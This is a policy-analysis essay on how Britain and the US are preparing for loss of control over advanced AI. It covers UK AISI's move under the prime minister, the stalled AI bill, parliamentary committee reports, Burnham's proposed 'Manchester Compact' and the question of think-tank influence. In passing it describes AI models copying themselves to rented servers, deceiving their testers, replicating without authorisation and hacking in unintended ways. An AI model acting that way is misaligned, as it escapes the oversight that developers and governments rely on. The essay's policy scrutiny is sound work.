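UK AISI has moved closer to the prime minister. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up the science department that had housed the institute, and four days later he put Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, in charge of a new AI Taskforce that took over the institute and reports to Burnham (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). The institute's warnings now pass through fewer people on the way to him. But with the science department gone, it is unclear who would exercise the emergency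 powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet and would be a natural choice.

### The bill that never came

Labour's June 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation but named no bill. Early in 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation to align with the Trump administration. No bill had appeared by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

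Some peers have grown impatient with the government's approach. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, and cited MI5's warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a June debate another peer complained that "wait and see" had produced only piecemeal and voluntary action.

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government had two months to answer the report's 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee based its case on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so a bill could address most of its concerns without including emergency powers.

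MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with loss of control more directly. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes their questions for the companies, such as whether they would accept compulsory reporting of unauthorised replication and of evidence that human control may be failing. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger controls on training and on models used only inside a company.

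The select committee's recommendation is close to what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed a year earlier, but it also covers internal models, which were the source of the summer's worst incident. A select committee cannot require the government to adopt its recommendations.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded to some of this pressure on 30 November, when he gave evidence to senior MPs. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails.

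- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

In a letter dated 29 November, UK AISI's director and research director wrote that there was no known way to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

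The compact is so far a set of aims, and Burnham has published no text. UK AISI is to propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. If so, the bill could be delayed until the G20 finishes negotiating, and the compact alone would not give the government the power to order a company to hand over its logs.

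The Cabinet committee is a more immediate gain because it gives ministers a regular place to decide who would act. It is unclear from the announcement whether the committee will write a response plan.

### Cyber measures that also help

The firmest commitments in Burnham's announcement were about hacking. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres under its rules. The Budget had also added £500 million for AI-powered defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

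Measures against human hackers do not necessarily prepare a government for loss of control, because a model could misbehave without breaking into anything, for example by copying itself to servers it had rented or by deceiving the people testing it. Most of the measures in the table would not apply in such a case. The June executive order selects models by their hacking ability. CISA's exercises dealt with security incidents, the Fable 5 directive with foreign access, and the British bill with attacks on networks.

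Five measures qualify. The 2023 reporting duty has been repealed, the accord's monitoring of alignment is voluntary, and the compact's first guardrail is a proposal. The other two, UK AISI's research and the observatory it funds, produce knowledge.

The cyber measures are still worth having, because better defences protect hospitals from escaped AI agents as well as from criminals. But counting all this spending as preparation for loss of control would overstate how ready the country is.

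### Did think tanks cause any of this?

The best evidence of think-tank influence concerns the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order, which are no longer in force. In December 2023 Politico reported, partly from a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND had helped to draft the order and had promoted the requirements. RAND's influence came from experts whom the White House trusted while it was writing the order. RAND's report on loss of control, which recommends that governments "consider" mandatory reporting, played no part because it came out 21 months after the order.

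Several people with think-tank or research nonprofit backgrounds have taken government AI roles. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the White House, where he advised Biden on AI. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Jade Leung, a co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, joined UK AISI after working at OpenAI and later became the prime minister's AI adviser. Dean Ball left the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and was the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. Buchanan and Ball served administrations that took opposite views of compulsory reporting, so hiring from think tanks doesn't predict which policy a government will adopt.

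Governments also pay for the research. Britain commissioned RAND's 2025 report on loss of control, and UK AISI funds the observatory. This shows that officials were already worried, and the research may have helped them clarify their ideas, but governments don't always adopt the recommendations they commission. The State Department paid for Gladstone AI's plan to license the training of powerful models, but the US did not create a licensing agency.

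California has the clearest example of a report leading to a law. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group, whose three leaders included Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protections in its June 2025 report. SB 53 contained both, and its supporters credited the report. But SB 1047 had also contained both, so the experts probably did more to make these measures acceptable to the governor than to originate them.

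Dates rule out some other claims of influence. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a national laboratory to test advanced AI in June 2023, five months before UK AISI opened, but the government had already announced the taskforce that became UK AISI in April. A resemblance between a report and a policy is also weak evidence of influence when the policy is long. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the Action Plan, so almost any think tank could find one it supports. The head of the Special Competitive Studies Project praised the plan as the administration's most consequential AI policy so far (Bajraktari, in *Winning the AI Race*), but this is evidence only of agreement.

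A government's adoption of a proposal is stronger evidence of think-tank influence if few others were making it. Such proposals include monthly interviews with researchers at AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, a White House preparedness office and a five-level warning scale. There is no public sign that either government has adopted any of them. The Pentagon official's planned warning system might become something like the hotline, but officials have not linked it to a think tank.

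### Incidents, lobbying and geopolitics

Incidents explain the timing of the 2026 measures better than reports do. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and the accord's line about models that hack in unintended ways follows disclosures from three of the six signatories. In Britain, *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) found before Burnham took office that AI was not a priority for him. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 22 September he was promising to broker a global agreement through the G20. UK AISI's letter and the attack on the work and pensions ministry came two months later, so they can explain the urgency of his November statement but not the idea of a global agreement.

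Incidents put pressure on governments to act but don't determine which measures they choose. The preference for voluntary measures probably comes more from the companies' influence and the administration's dislike of regulation than from any incident. For example, the final version of the June order gave the government a shorter period of early access than the drafts had. But some companies have also lobbied for stricter rules, with Anthropic asking for a statutory power to block unsafe models and OpenAI asking California for a stricter law.

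Companies also have access to government that think tanks rarely match. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. In a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. The letter does not show that Clifford changed any policy. Onwurah also asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

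Rivalry between countries has mostly hindered binding rules. Trump presented regulation as an obstacle to American leadership when he repealed the 2023 order, and Britain's bill reportedly stalled because of Washington. Rivalry can also push a government to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Fable 5 directive, and the British technology secretary had warned that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. But a country could acquire its own chips, data centres and models and still have no plan for a model that its operators could no longer control.
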